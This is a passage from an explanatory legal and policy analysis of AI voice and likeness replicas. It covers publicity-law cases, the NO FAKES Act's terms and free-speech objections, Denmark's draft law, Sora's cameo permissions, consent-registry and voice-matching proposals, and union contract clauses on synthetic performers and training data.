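The law on blended voices is also unsettled. Lehrman and Sage alleged direct copies, and Oetken contrasted taking a whole voice with taking a few attributes such as tone or pitch. His reasoning suggests that if a developer mixed two actors' voices until even their friends couldn't confidently recognize either one, neither actor would have a publicity claim. It suggests the same for the thousands of people whose speech was used only to train a model on how voices vary, though the Suno and narrators' cases may prompt judges to address that question directly.

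No judge has had to set damages for a cloned voice. The juries in the Midler and Waits cases each considered a single advertising campaign, and both singers were stars with established fees. Lehrman estimates that his clone may have been used in hundreds of thousands of projects, for which he has received $1,200.

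## Should everyone have a right against digital replicas?

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give everyone a federal right to decide who may publish digital replicas of their voice or appearance. At present, an actor like Paul Lehrman has to rely on whichever state's law applies. If students post a fake video of their schoolteacher, her state's publicity law may not help her because it may cover only advertising. The federal right would not depend on whether the person is famous or the replica is used commercially.

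The NO FAKES Act introduced in May 2026 is the bill's fourth version in about three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, are the main sponsors of the Senate bill, S. 4591. The terms below come from the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a rewritten text that Coons and Blackburn put forward.

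### What the bill covers

The bill defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. The performance must be one the person never gave, or a real one whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. Remixes and remasters that the copyright holder authorises do not count.

The bill's definition depends on whom the replica sounds like, regardless of what the developer built it from. That could help David Greene, the former NPR host suing Google, because he would not have to prove that Google used his broadcasts. The bill exempts a "purely coincidental" resemblance, unless the person is publicly recognised and has a commercially valuable voice. Google would still be liable only if it knew the voice was an unauthorised replica, or deliberately avoided knowing. The bill does not cover human imitators,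 so Bette Midler would still have needed California law to sue Ford.

Under the bill, making a replica is lawful, but making it public creates liability. Blackburn has promoted the bill partly as protection against scams. It would cover a fake celebrity endorsement on a social network, but probably not a phone call in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to deceive one person. Such a call is already fraud, and a scammer abroad is unlikely to fear a civil suit.

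The bill also makes a company liable for a tool that it primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual", that has little other commercial use, or that it knowingly markets for that purpose. Other suppliers are not liable for what users publish with their tools. The maker of a general voice cloner would therefore be better protected than under the Illinois law, which can hold a toolmaker liable for continuing to facilitate a particular violation after learning of it.

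The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", such as a film or a song, except for claims that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the Illinois replica law both predate the cut-off and would survive. Washington's 2026 law would be displaced where it concerns expressive works. New York's position is less clear. Its law on dead performers predates the cut-off, but the legislature removed the disclaimer loophole only in December 2025, so a film studio might argue that only the old, weaker version survives. State laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas would survive whatever their date.

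### Takedowns and damages

Someone who finds a fake of herself online would send the platform a notice identifying the clip and stating her good-faith belief that it is an unauthorised replica and that the main exceptions do not apply. To keep its protection from liability, the platform would have to remove the clip as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match its digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. If cropping or re-recording a copy changes its code, she would have to send another notice.

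The uploader can reply with a counter-notice. The office of Rep. Salazar, a House sponsor, presents this as a safeguard for free speech, but the requirements are demanding. He must sign the counter-notice in front of a notary, give his address, swear that the removal was a mistake and accept that he can be sued in federal court. The person who complained does not need a notary. The platform then sends her the counter-notice, including his address. If she has not sued, it may restore the clip after at least 14 days, but it does not have to.

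The timing matters most for political satire. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential candidacy. Suppose the bill had been law and the video had been taken down after a notice on 25 October. If Kohls had found a notary and replied within three days, the video could have returned on 11 November at the earliest, six days after the election.

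Anyone who loses a case under the bill owes the victim's losses plus their own profits, or a fixed minimum if that is greater:

| Who published the replica | Minimum award |
|---|---|
| A private individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

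A platform in the last row would reach the maximum after 150 displays of one clip, which could take less than a minute on a busy site. A site that hosts users' uploads would be presumed to be in that row if it had not registered a contact for notices with the Copyright Office. The owner of a small fan forum might easily not know about this requirement.

The minimum awards would make some lawsuits worthwhile for people who are not famous. Linnea Sage could show little financial loss from any single clip in her cloned voice. With a $25,000 minimum and a rule that losing defendants pay the plaintiff's legal fees, a lawyer might take a case like hers without charging in advance. The plaintiff would also have three years from discovering the violation to sue, compared with one year from publication in New York. The bill would not help Sage herself, because it applies only to conduct after enactment.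 It also exempts conduct that an older contract covers, so a company with a vague clause from 2016 could keep relying on it unless state law made the clause unenforceable.

### The free-speech objection

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla still raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Padilla thought the text was much improved but wanted its duties better tailored to "platforms of all sizes", among others. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 24 June, and the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) lists fifteen co-sponsors.

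On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but can be blocked by any one senator. Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying Politico's account, reports that he thought the bill was not ready and asked whether it might cover the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from sites like The Onion. Coons answered that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after hearings, technical advice and committee votes. The dispute is also partly about strategy, because Blackburn had been trying to combine the bill with child-safety rules and limits on state AI laws, and Cruz had told Trump that this larger package could not pass the Senate.

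The Onion would have a good defence. The bill excludes replicas in news reports about the replicas themselves, in documentaries and biographies, and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", provided the use is consistent with the public interest. It also excludes fleeting uses. None of these exclusions protects sexually explicit replicas. Some of the Trump images would also count as satire, though a judge would have to decide what makes satire "bona fide". A video that shows an opponent confessing to something he never did might not qualify.

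Critics worry more about what happens before a judge is involved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill in that form. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it "another layer of internet censorship" that misses the real privacy harms of replicas. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which litigates free-speech cases, has also criticised the bill. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, told Roll Call that the bill creates "a dangerous financial incentive" for platforms to remove lawful content.

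The bill's text largely supports the point about incentives. A platform that leaves up a clip it believes is satire risks at least $25,000 plus the other side's legal fees if a court disagrees, while taking the clip down carries almost no risk. The bill limits a platform to paying actual damages if it reasonably believed the clip was not a digital replica. That helps with a cartoon or a lookalike, but not with a satirical clone of a politician's voice, which is plainly a replica. The limit does not cover a reasonable belief that the satire exclusion applies, which is the belief platforms would most often need to rely on.

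Blackburn replied on the Senate floor that the bill would not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline, and Coons called it "a real compromise", according to Roll Call. The sponsors' best argument is the bill's penalty for false notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that a clip is unauthorised, or that no exclusion applies, owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. That should deter a press office from sending notices against every unflattering video. It would do less to deter a politician who sincerely thinks a cruel parody isn't parody, and Kohls would have to sue to collect.

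The bill could also expose anonymous critics. A right holder can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena that makes a platform identify the person behind a clip, and the clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order. The applicant must swear to use the name only to protect rights under the bill, but no judge first considers whether the clip was lawful satire.

Supporters of such a right include SAG-AFTRA, whose open letter gathered more than 16,000 signatures, YouTube, and TikTok, which Bev Standing sued over her synthetic voice. According to *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, from the record companies' association RIAA, the administration's national AI framework also recommends such a law. Large platforms already run takedown systems for copyright, so a notice-based rule would probably cost them less than it would cost a new competitor.

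### How courts weigh a likeness against expression

Even if the bill passed, a defendant could still argue that the First Amendment protects a use outside the listed exclusions. Hugo Zacchini's case gives little guidance, since the station broadcast his entire act. Lower courts have had to develop tests for works that use part of someone's identity in something new.

The best-known test is "transformative use," which California's Supreme Court adopted in Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup (2001). Saderup sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and the company that owned the dead comedians' publicity rights sued. The court borrowed an idea from fair use in copyright and asked whether the likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of the work. An artist who adds significant creative elements wins. Saderup lost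 because his drawing, though skilful, was a faithful portrait whose value came from the Stooges' fame.

Two years later the same court protected a comic book whose villains, Johnny and Edgar Autumn, were half-human, half-worm brothers with long white hair, plainly based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. Fans who wanted a picture of the Winters would not have bought the comic as a substitute.

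Disputes over video games came closer to the issue of digital replicas. No Doubt had licensed its members' likenesses for the game Band Hero, but players could make the band's avatars sing other groups' songs. In 2011 a California appeals court held that the use was not transformative, because the avatars were literal copies doing what the band was famous for. In 2013 two federal appeals courts reached the same conclusion about Electronic Arts games that recreated college footballers with their real heights, weights and jersey numbers.

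Under these cases, a digital replica looks almost certain to fail because it is by definition realistic and identifiable. But much depends on what the court examines. The majorities in the football cases focused on the player's avatar, while the dissenting judges wanted to consider the whole game, including its stadiums, invented seasons and the user's choices. If a court looks only at the replica, a feature film with a cloned actor in one scene has the same problem as a T-shirt. If it looks at the whole film, the producer will often win, and the actor may have little protection in the kind of work where a replica is most likely to replace him.

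Other courts apply different tests. In 2003, Missouri's Supreme Court asked whether a comic book had mainly exploited the commercial value of hockey player Tony Twist's name, and ruled for Twist. In 2018, a California appeals court rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her, holding that the First Amendment lets film-makers portray real people without buying the rights.

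The bill avoids these tests by listing exemptions. A drama would need permission to use a replica of de Havilland as an invented countess. A drama that used a replica of her as herself would be exempt unless it gave viewers the false impression that they were watching authentic footage. A disclaimer is no defence under another clause, but a producer could still cite a caption as evidence that nobody was misled.

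The U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 report on digital replicas advised Congress to pass a federal law that protects everyone and covers non-commercial uses. Rather than a fixed list of exemptions, it recommended that courts balance the interests in each case, because a list can be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. A list does give a documentary maker something to show an insurer. But a list with phrases such as "some degree of fictionalization" and "consistent with the public interest" would still leave much of the balancing to judges.

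### Who ends up owning the replica?

The law professor Jennifer Rothman has raised a different concern, that a right meant to protect people can be turned against them. In The Inalienable Right of Publicity (2012), she argued that if people can sell the right to their identity outright, the buyer gains power over how they appear in public and what they seem to endorse, and creditors may try to seize the right too. In 2006, Ron Goldman's family asked a California court to transfer O.J. Simpson's publicity rights to them towards the unpaid civil judgment against him for Goldman's death, but the court refused.

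Replicas make the worry more serious. A company that bought a singer's publicity rights in 1990 could license her photographs and her name, but it could not make her record new songs. With a voice clone, it can release new songs that she dislikes, and the public may think she chose them.

The Copyright Office accepted the core of this argument. It advised Congress to let people license their replicas, since many performers want the income, but to forbid them from assigning the right. The bill follows that advice. During a person's life the right is "not assignable", including through bankruptcy or a court order, and a licence can last at most ten years. The licence must be in writing, contain a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses" and be signed by the person depicted. The signature requirement would stop an adult performer's agent from signing alone, as New York courts have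 sometimes allowed. A child's licence can last at most five years, ends when the child turns 18 and needs a court's approval.

These are real limits, but an exclusive ten-year licence can feel much like a sale. Suppose a 22-year-old singer signs a recording contract that gives her label such a licence to use her replica in "studio albums and music videos released under this agreement". That description is probably specific enough for the bill. The label can then release an album she never sang, and she cannot license her replica to anybody else for those uses until she is 32. The bill doesn't require the label to pay her or get her approval for each song. After the licence expires, the label can keep selling the replica recordings it has already made if the contract allows it.

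Non-union workers outside entertainment are in an even weaker position. A call centre could require a new employee to license her voice for "answering customer calls by automated means" for ten years as a condition of the job. The licence would be valid because it clearly described the use and she signed it, and the company could dismiss her after a month and keep using her voice. The film actors' agreement requires studios to pay for the days a replica replaces and bars them from asking at hiring for consent to unrelated productions. The bill borrows the union's wording on specific descriptions but omits the rules on pay and timing that give the wording much of its value. A union contract that addresses replicas can replace the bill's licence rules, including the ten-year cap, presumably because the sponsors trusted unions to bargain for something at least as good.

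A record label with an exclusive contract can also sue over a clone of its artist, as it can in Tennessee and Illinois. The definition of "right holder" includes anyone whose licence gives them the power to authorise replicas. It is unclear whether a replica counts as authorised if the singer approves it and her label does not.

The ban on selling the right ends at death, and heirs can then transfer it like any other property. The right lasts ten years after death, then renews for five years at a time, up to seventy years after death, if someone has used the person's voice or likeness publicly with permission. An old recording on sale counts as use. The right also applies to people who died long before the bill. Elvis Presley died in August 1977, so his estate could register within 90 days of the law taking effect and keep renewing until August 2047. Presley never had the chance to agree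 or object to a replica, and the estate's interest is mainly financial, so Rothman's worry about losing control of one's own identity applies differently to him. Living singers may have the most at stake, because they would have to compete with his replica.

### Denmark's approach

In 2025, Denmark's government published a draft amendment to the country's copyright act. It would protect everyone, famous or not, against realistic digital imitations of their face, voice and other personal characteristics if someone makes the imitations available to the public without consent. Performers would get separate protection against imitations of their performances. Both protections would last for 50 years after death.

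Although the rules sit in the copyright act, the general right resembles a privacy right more than a copyright, since a person's face is not a work that anyone created. Using that act would let Parliament rely on familiar procedures for removing infringing material. Denmark did not need to invent a takedown system, because the Digital Services Act already requires platforms in the European Union to deal with notices about illegal content. The draft also has no counterpart to the bill's fixed minimum awards. A victim would rely on ordinary Danish compensation rules, under which a person with no measurable loss may recover little, but a platform has less reason to remove a doubtful clip as a precaution.

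The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of those in power or of society. The exemption can be lost when the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. An American court would probably regard that limit with suspicion, because false speech has considerable constitutional protection in the United States. In October 2024, in a case that Kohls brought over his Harris parody, a federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes because the law probably violated the First Amendment.

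The Danish government planned for its amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026, though the final text and date may differ from the draft.

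## Can consent rules govern what a model produces?

A film studio that wants a replica of an actor knows whom to ask and usually has weeks to do it. Users of a general-purpose model, which is trained on many people's data, can name any actor and expect a result within minutes. To apply the studio's consent requirement, the company running the model has to check each request. This is easiest when the output would show an identifiable person, because that person can give or refuse consent.

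### Sora's permission settings

OpenAI built a consent check into Sora 2, a video model that it released on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing ten-second clips. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) described a "cameo" feature that let users appear in clips after they followed instructions to prove who they were. They could then let friends use their likeness and received a notice when somebody did. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could withdraw permission, and the company blocked depictions of public figures who had not opted in. As written, the policy was stricter than most state publicity laws, since it required permission in advance whether or not a clip advertised anything.

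The permission was too broad, though. According to 9to5Mac, users could choose who used their likeness but at first had almost no control over what those people did with it, and OpenAI then added a safety tool. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use hers, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. She recognised it as fetish content, and the stranger's profile was full of similar videos of other women. Willison, in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubted that any filter could protect people from this, because there are so many fetishes.

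Under the film actors' agreement, a studio could not have relied on Notopoulos's permission, because it described no use. A studio can describe the use because it knows which scene it wants to make, but nobody can describe in advance what millions of strangers will type. Limiting the permission to friends is a partial substitute for describing the use, since knowing the person makes up for some of the uncertainty about what they will make. When OpenAI extended cameos to pets and invented characters, Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* listed permission settings from "Only me" through "People I approve" and "Mutuals" to "Everyone".

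During the invite-only launch, OpenAI's block on public figures also failed to stop users from generating videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. United Talent Agency had already called the uncompensated use of its clients' likenesses "exploitation, not innovation", as MPR News (2025) reported. On 20 October 2025 OpenAI, Cranston, the union and talent agencies issued a joint statement, reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). In it, OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails. The parties also backed the NO FAKES Act.

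Cranston got results within three weeks, much faster than any of the lawsuits over cloned voices, but he had a union, an agent and a famous face. The statement gave performers a company's promise rather than an enforceable contract. It also did not specifically help someone like Notopoulos, whose problem was a permission she had given.

OpenAI treated the dead differently from the living. Users could generate videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his daughter, Bernice King, objected to how they were depicting him. The company then paused such videos but maintained that there are free-speech interests in depicting historical figures (Fortune, 2025). In practice, users needed a living person's consent but could depict a dead person until a relative noticed and objected.

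OpenAI later relaxed its consent check for some living people too. Under *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload pictures of other people after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI applied tighter content limits to these videos than to those with registered likenesses, but it no longer confirmed consent with the person pictured. An uploader willing to make a fake video of a colleague would presumably also lie about having their consent.

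Sora closed too soon to show whether its controls would have held up. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. The app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the interface for outside developers to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, which also promised permanent deletion of users' data. The company told Engadget that it needed to focus, that demand for computing power was growing, and that the team would work on simulations for robotics. It did not mention likeness disputes. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had announced plans to make money from cameos, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a post on the University of Miami Law Review's site. The closure ended a possible test of whether ordinary people would earn anything from the use of their likenesses. Disney's deal to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora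 also ended, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported.

### Checking permission at the request

Sora's settings covered a person's face and voice. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check for any work, voice or style that a user names. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a major record business. In their view, consent to training is a single yes or no that covers every later use, while the company can see from a request which artist the user wants and sometimes what the result is for.

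Their system has two AI agents and a database called the Consent Registry:

1. A user types a request, and the first agent picks out the people and works it refers to.
2. The second agent decides which of them have rights attached and asks the registry for the owners' conditions.
3. The registry sends back the conditions. Anyone who isn't in it counts as having refused.
4. The second agent compares the request with the conditions. If they fit, the model generates the output. Otherwise the first agent tells the user and suggests a request that would pass.
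5. The system logs the output and later downloads, so that it can credit the rights holders and make them eligible for payment.

Rights holders can change or revoke their conditions, set an end date and see who has made requests. They can also limit use to certain purposes, for example by allowing a clip on social media but not in an advertisement.

The case study is a request to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes, who in real life offered her voice to the public in a pilot scheme with two music companies. The registry has no entry for the song. Its entry for Grimes allows people to combine her voice with their own material, but not to transform an existing work with it. The system therefore refuses, and the user could try again with an original song.

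The example works, but the result depends on how the first agent interprets the request. Someone who writes "sing my song in Grimes's voice" could be asking to combine two ingredients, which Grimes allows, or to transform one of them, which she doesn't. A human licensing clerk would know what Grimes meant, while an agent has to sort the request into the paper's categories first. A single recording can also have several owners, including singers, a songwriter, a producer and a label, and the paper leaves open what happens when they disagree.

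Hutiri and colleagues present an argument and a design, but no working system. They acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately such agents could check permission, who should run the registry, or which country's law should apply. They also expect users to try to trick the system, and famous artists to get most of the requests and therefore most of the money.

There are two bigger gaps. First, a check on names does nothing when users don't type one, and David Greene doesn't allege that users asked NotebookLM for his voice. Second, the paper treats consent as implicit when users supply their own photo or song, so the system would have to verify that the material is theirs. A person who uploads somebody else's voicemail greeting and calls it "my voice" would get through.

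### Matching voices against a register

To catch that upload, the company would have to compare voices instead of names. Suppose it keeps a register of N people who have refused permission and compares every output with all of their voices. Let f be the probability that an output imitating none of them falsely matches any given voice on the register. If the comparisons are independent, the output avoids all N false matches with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

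| Voices on the register | f = 0.0001 (one in 10,000) | f = 0.000001 (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per name, the check works well for a hundred film stars. With 10,000 names, which is small for an actors' union, a company that blocked every match would refuse nearly two-thirds of innocent requests. The NO FAKES Act would protect everyone in the country, and keeping false alarms at 1% with that many voices would require an error rate of about one in 30 billion per name.

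The independence assumption is wrong because all the comparisons involve the same output. An ordinary-sounding voice resembles many registered voices, while a peculiar one may resemble none. In an extreme case, a tenth of outputs have a one-in-1,000 chance of matching each registered voice and the rest have no chance. The average is still one in 10,000, but with 10,000 registered voices only about 10% of outputs would match anything, instead of 63%. The company would refuse far fewer outputs overall, but it would refuse nearly everything in that tenth, perhaps because those voices share an accent with many registered actors.

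Published error rates for speaker recognition are much higher than one in 10,000, although they aren't strictly comparable. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used model from 2020, had an equal error rate of 0.87% on VoxCeleb1, a standard test made from recordings of celebrities. This means that, at the setting where the two error rates are equal, the model accepted the wrong speaker 0.87% of the time and rejected the right one 0.87% of the time. At that rate, and assuming independence again, checking outputs against a register of only 100 voices would produce a false match for about 58% of innocent outputs. Newer models do better, and a company could choose a stricter setting, but it would then miss more clones. The test also used recordings of real people, and error rates may differ for cloned speech.

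Checks that need only one comparison produce fewer false matches than searches through a register. Sora's cameo had to check only that the person in front of the camera was the person in the file. A voice-cloning company could likewise ask whoever uploads a clip to read a random sentence aloud, then compare the two recordings. That would stop most people who upload a stranger's voice. A register search is necessary only when nobody has said whose voice it might be, and a match is then better treated as a reason for human review than as a reason to refuse.

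### When the output copies nobody

No register could help with a synthetic performer, because it is not recognisable as any real person. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the studios, a character is not a synthetic performer if a human voices it or a studio hired an actor to play it. The studio must notify the union and bargain only when a synthetic performer takes a human role that would otherwise have gone to a union member. Non-human characters are exempt because studios had long made them without actors.

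The 2023 agreement requires an individual's consent in one case, when a studio puts a performer's name and facial feature into a prompt and the resulting character has that performer's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears. The performer can also bargain over a fee. If the character has one actor's eyes and another's mouth, both must agree. The clause doesn't cover a borrowed voice or walk, and a studio that used a photograph without a name could argue that it doesn't apply. Once the performer has agreed, the studio owes the union no further talks or payment for that character, so one cheap individual deal can replace the collective one.

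The union got a broader rule from advertisers. Under the 2025 commercials contract, as SAG-AFTRA (2025) summarises it, a producer who creates a synthetic performer by prompting with an identified performer's "name, photograph, image or recording" needs that person's consent and must pay at least a session fee, even if the result doesn't resemble them. This rule is easier to apply than a test of resemblance because it depends on what somebody typed or uploaded, though the union would still need to see the prompts.

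If no individual performer is used in the prompt, the commercials contract sets a price instead of requiring consent. Advertisers may not use synthetic performers mainly to save money on actors. If a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human on camera, the producer pays 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees and benefit contributions, into the union's benefit funds. A replica's owner would earn the same multiple, so an advertiser saves nothing on fees by using a synthetic performer instead of a replica. The contract sets no price for a commercial with no human on camera, and the two sides must bargain over it.

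In 2026 the union was expected to ask the studios for a similar payment, known in the business as the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called this a non-starter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Under the test the sides settled on, producers agree that they do not intend to use a "Synthetic" in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to the Association of Talent Agents. They must also show that value in comparison with a digital replica of a real performer.

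Suppose a director wants a synthetic performer to play a stuntman who falls from a helicopter without a parachute. Under the 2023 terms, the studio only had to notify the union and offer to discuss payment. Now it would have to explain why a replica of a consenting stunt performer couldn't do the fall. The union's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between what the two technologies can do, so few producers should be able to pass this test. If he is right, the test mostly moves work from synthetic performers to replicas, which benefits the performers whose replicas studios choose. But a studio could still pass by using a well-known actor's replica in a part that would have given an unknown actor a first job.

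The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap. A studio might argue that a synthetic actor adds value by appearing in forty countries' versions of a series, while the union would call that a cost saving. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reported that some members think the phrase is too vague to enforce. The union cannot strike over AI until 2030, but a studio that breaks the rules still risks damages, and Crabtree-Ireland expects the bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month. That delay may cost more than hiring an actor for a one-week part at the $4,456 minimum, but it would be a small expense for a synthetic lead in a long series.

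These clauses replace individual consent with collective bargaining, and neither an individual actor nor the union can veto a synthetic performer. Bargaining still suits the problem better than individual consent would. If a studio needed every actor's permission to use an invented character, it would never get it. If it needed only one actor's permission, somebody short of work would always agree, and the rest would face the same competition. Only a body that negotiates for all actors can set a price that none of them undercuts. That price binds only companies that sign the union's contracts. An advertiser outside the union system can use an invented face without paying performers, though states such as New York require a label.

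### Should a style need permission?

Artists often object to outputs that copy none of their works but look or sound like something they would have made. In early 2025, many people turned their photos into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Copyright has traditionally allowed work in another artist's style, as long as it doesn't take significant expressive parts of the original. Hutiri and colleagues expect this to continue, but they want artists to be able to refuse imitation of their style.

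The argument for protection is that a user who types an illustrator's name wants something the illustrator took years to develop, and the company running the model earns money from supplying it. In Hugo Zacchini's case, the Supreme Court was concerned with performers' incentives, and the same concern applies to an illustrator whose clients can now get a passable imitation in seconds. Human imitators have always existed, but they charged for their time and could only take on so much work.

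On the other side, Hutiri and colleagues concede that style is hard to define and quantify. False matches would be far more likely than with voices, because there is no fact to check against, as there is about whose voice is on a recording. Most artists also learned by imitating others, and a right over style would let established artists charge beginners for learning the same way. The right would often belong to a company. A rule that protected the Ghibli look would presumably give it to the studio, although hundreds of animators helped to create it. Traditional music has the opposite problem, since the communities that keep it alive may not regard it as anyone's property, and no one can consent on behalf of a whole genre. American courts would also have free-speech objections to a law that stopped people from painting in a certain style.

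These objections are strong against a right over everything that resembles an artist's work, but weaker against a rule about names, like the one in the commercials contract. A rule requiring commercial services to get an artist's permission before acting on a prompt that names her would not restrict human imitators or require anyone to define her style. It would need exceptions for parody and teaching. Users could also avoid it easily, because a prompt for "hand-painted Japanese animation with soft watercolour skies" gets close to Ghibli's style without naming the studio. However, clients have always been able to give human illustrators the same description.

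A consent rule for artists' names in prompts would mainly benefit artists who are famous enough for users to name. A freelance illustrator who loses commissions to a general-purpose model may never be named in a prompt. If the model learned from her pictures, the only time to ask for her consent is before training.

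## Can consent rules govern training data?

Many actors wanted the 2023 film agreement to forbid studios from training AI on their work. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use*, the studios wanted nearly the opposite, since they proposed scans of background actors that could also have been used to train generative AI systems without the actors' consent. Neither side got what it wanted in the signed agreement, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), in which the studios only promise to meet the union regularly and discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" when footage or sound is used for training.

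That promise applies only when the training is meant to create synthetic performers for new productions, so a studio that trained a model to translate dialogue would not have to discuss it. The promise does cover footage made under earlier agreements, so the union could at least raise the use of a 1990s sitcom.

SAG-AFTRA told members that a ban on training "was not something that we could achieve in this round", because courts and the Copyright Office would also be making rules on it. The union said it could return to the subject if they found that training requires consent. Ownership probably mattered too, since studios own the films they would be copying, and the union has to concede something else to get any limit on that.

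The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which had settled its own strike a few weeks earlier, won slightly stronger written terms. Its 2023 contract reserves the guild's right to argue that training on writers' material violates the contract or other law (WGA, *Know Your Rights*, 2026). However, nothing in the deal stopped studios from training on scripts they own (Fortune, 2023). The actors' union said it had kept the same right without writing it down, and the directors' contract did not mention training.

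### Union consent in advertising

Advertisers agreed to much more in the commercials contract they signed with SAG-AFTRA (2025). A producer may not use work done under the contract to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. The rule applies to training from 2025 onwards, even on older commercials. SAG-AFTRA (2025) called these terms its first restrictions on training.

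However, the union gives this consent. In its summary for members, SAG-AFTRA promises no training on performers' data "without consent", which an actress could easily take to mean her own, but she cannot veto a licence that the union approves. Lacking a veto may matter less than it seems, because a developer needs a great many voices and rarely cares which ones. If she alone refused, the developer would leave her out and train on everybody else.

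The clause is weaker once a commercial is sold. The seller is no longer responsible for it, and the buyer signs a form that spells out only the replica rules. The form commits the buyer to the contract's other relevant provisions but does not mention training.

### The 2026 film clause

A year after the advertisers, the film studios agreed to a different clause. According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary of the 2026 agreement, a studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses performances for pay to an unaffiliated company that will use them to train a "public-facing, commercially-available" generative system. If the union asks, the studio must also meet it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. The writers' contract, in the text published by the WGA (2026), has nearly the same clause for scripts. Jackson Lewis' *AI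 Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) reports that the directors also won transparency duties on such licences.

Suppose a studio licenses all nine seasons of a hospital drama to an AI company for $20 million. The union gets a letter and can have a meeting if it wants one. An actress who appeared in six of the seasons has no right to either, and the studio may keep the whole $20 million.

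Several likely arrangements don't even require the letter:

- A studio trains its own model on its own films.
- An affiliated company does the training. Amazon owns a film studio and also develops AI models, so it could apparently pass footage from one part of the business to the other without telling the union.
- The resulting system is private. In 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its catalogue, for Lionsgate's own film-makers. A deal like that would seem to fall outside the clause.
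- The studio receives no compensation. If it swapped footage for free use of the finished software, the two sides could argue about whether the software counts as payment.
- A developer copies the films without a licence.

Neither the actors' clause, as summarised, nor the writers' clause sets a deadline for notice, so a studio could give notice after the training had finished. The writers' clause preserves the guild's right under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the AI rules. That right may be more useful than the notice, since the guild can use it without waiting for a studio to decide that a licence qualifies.

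### Why publicity law does not reach training

The contracts matter so much because a publicity claim needs a recognisable person. Suppose a developer trains a speech model on recordings by 5,000 narrators, one of whom has read sixty audiobooks. A publisher then uses the model to narrate a thriller in a voice that resembles none of them. That narrator may have lost a job to software that her recordings helped very slightly to improve. But her voice isn't recognisable in the thriller, so on Judge Breyer's reasoning in the Greene case she has no publicity claim.

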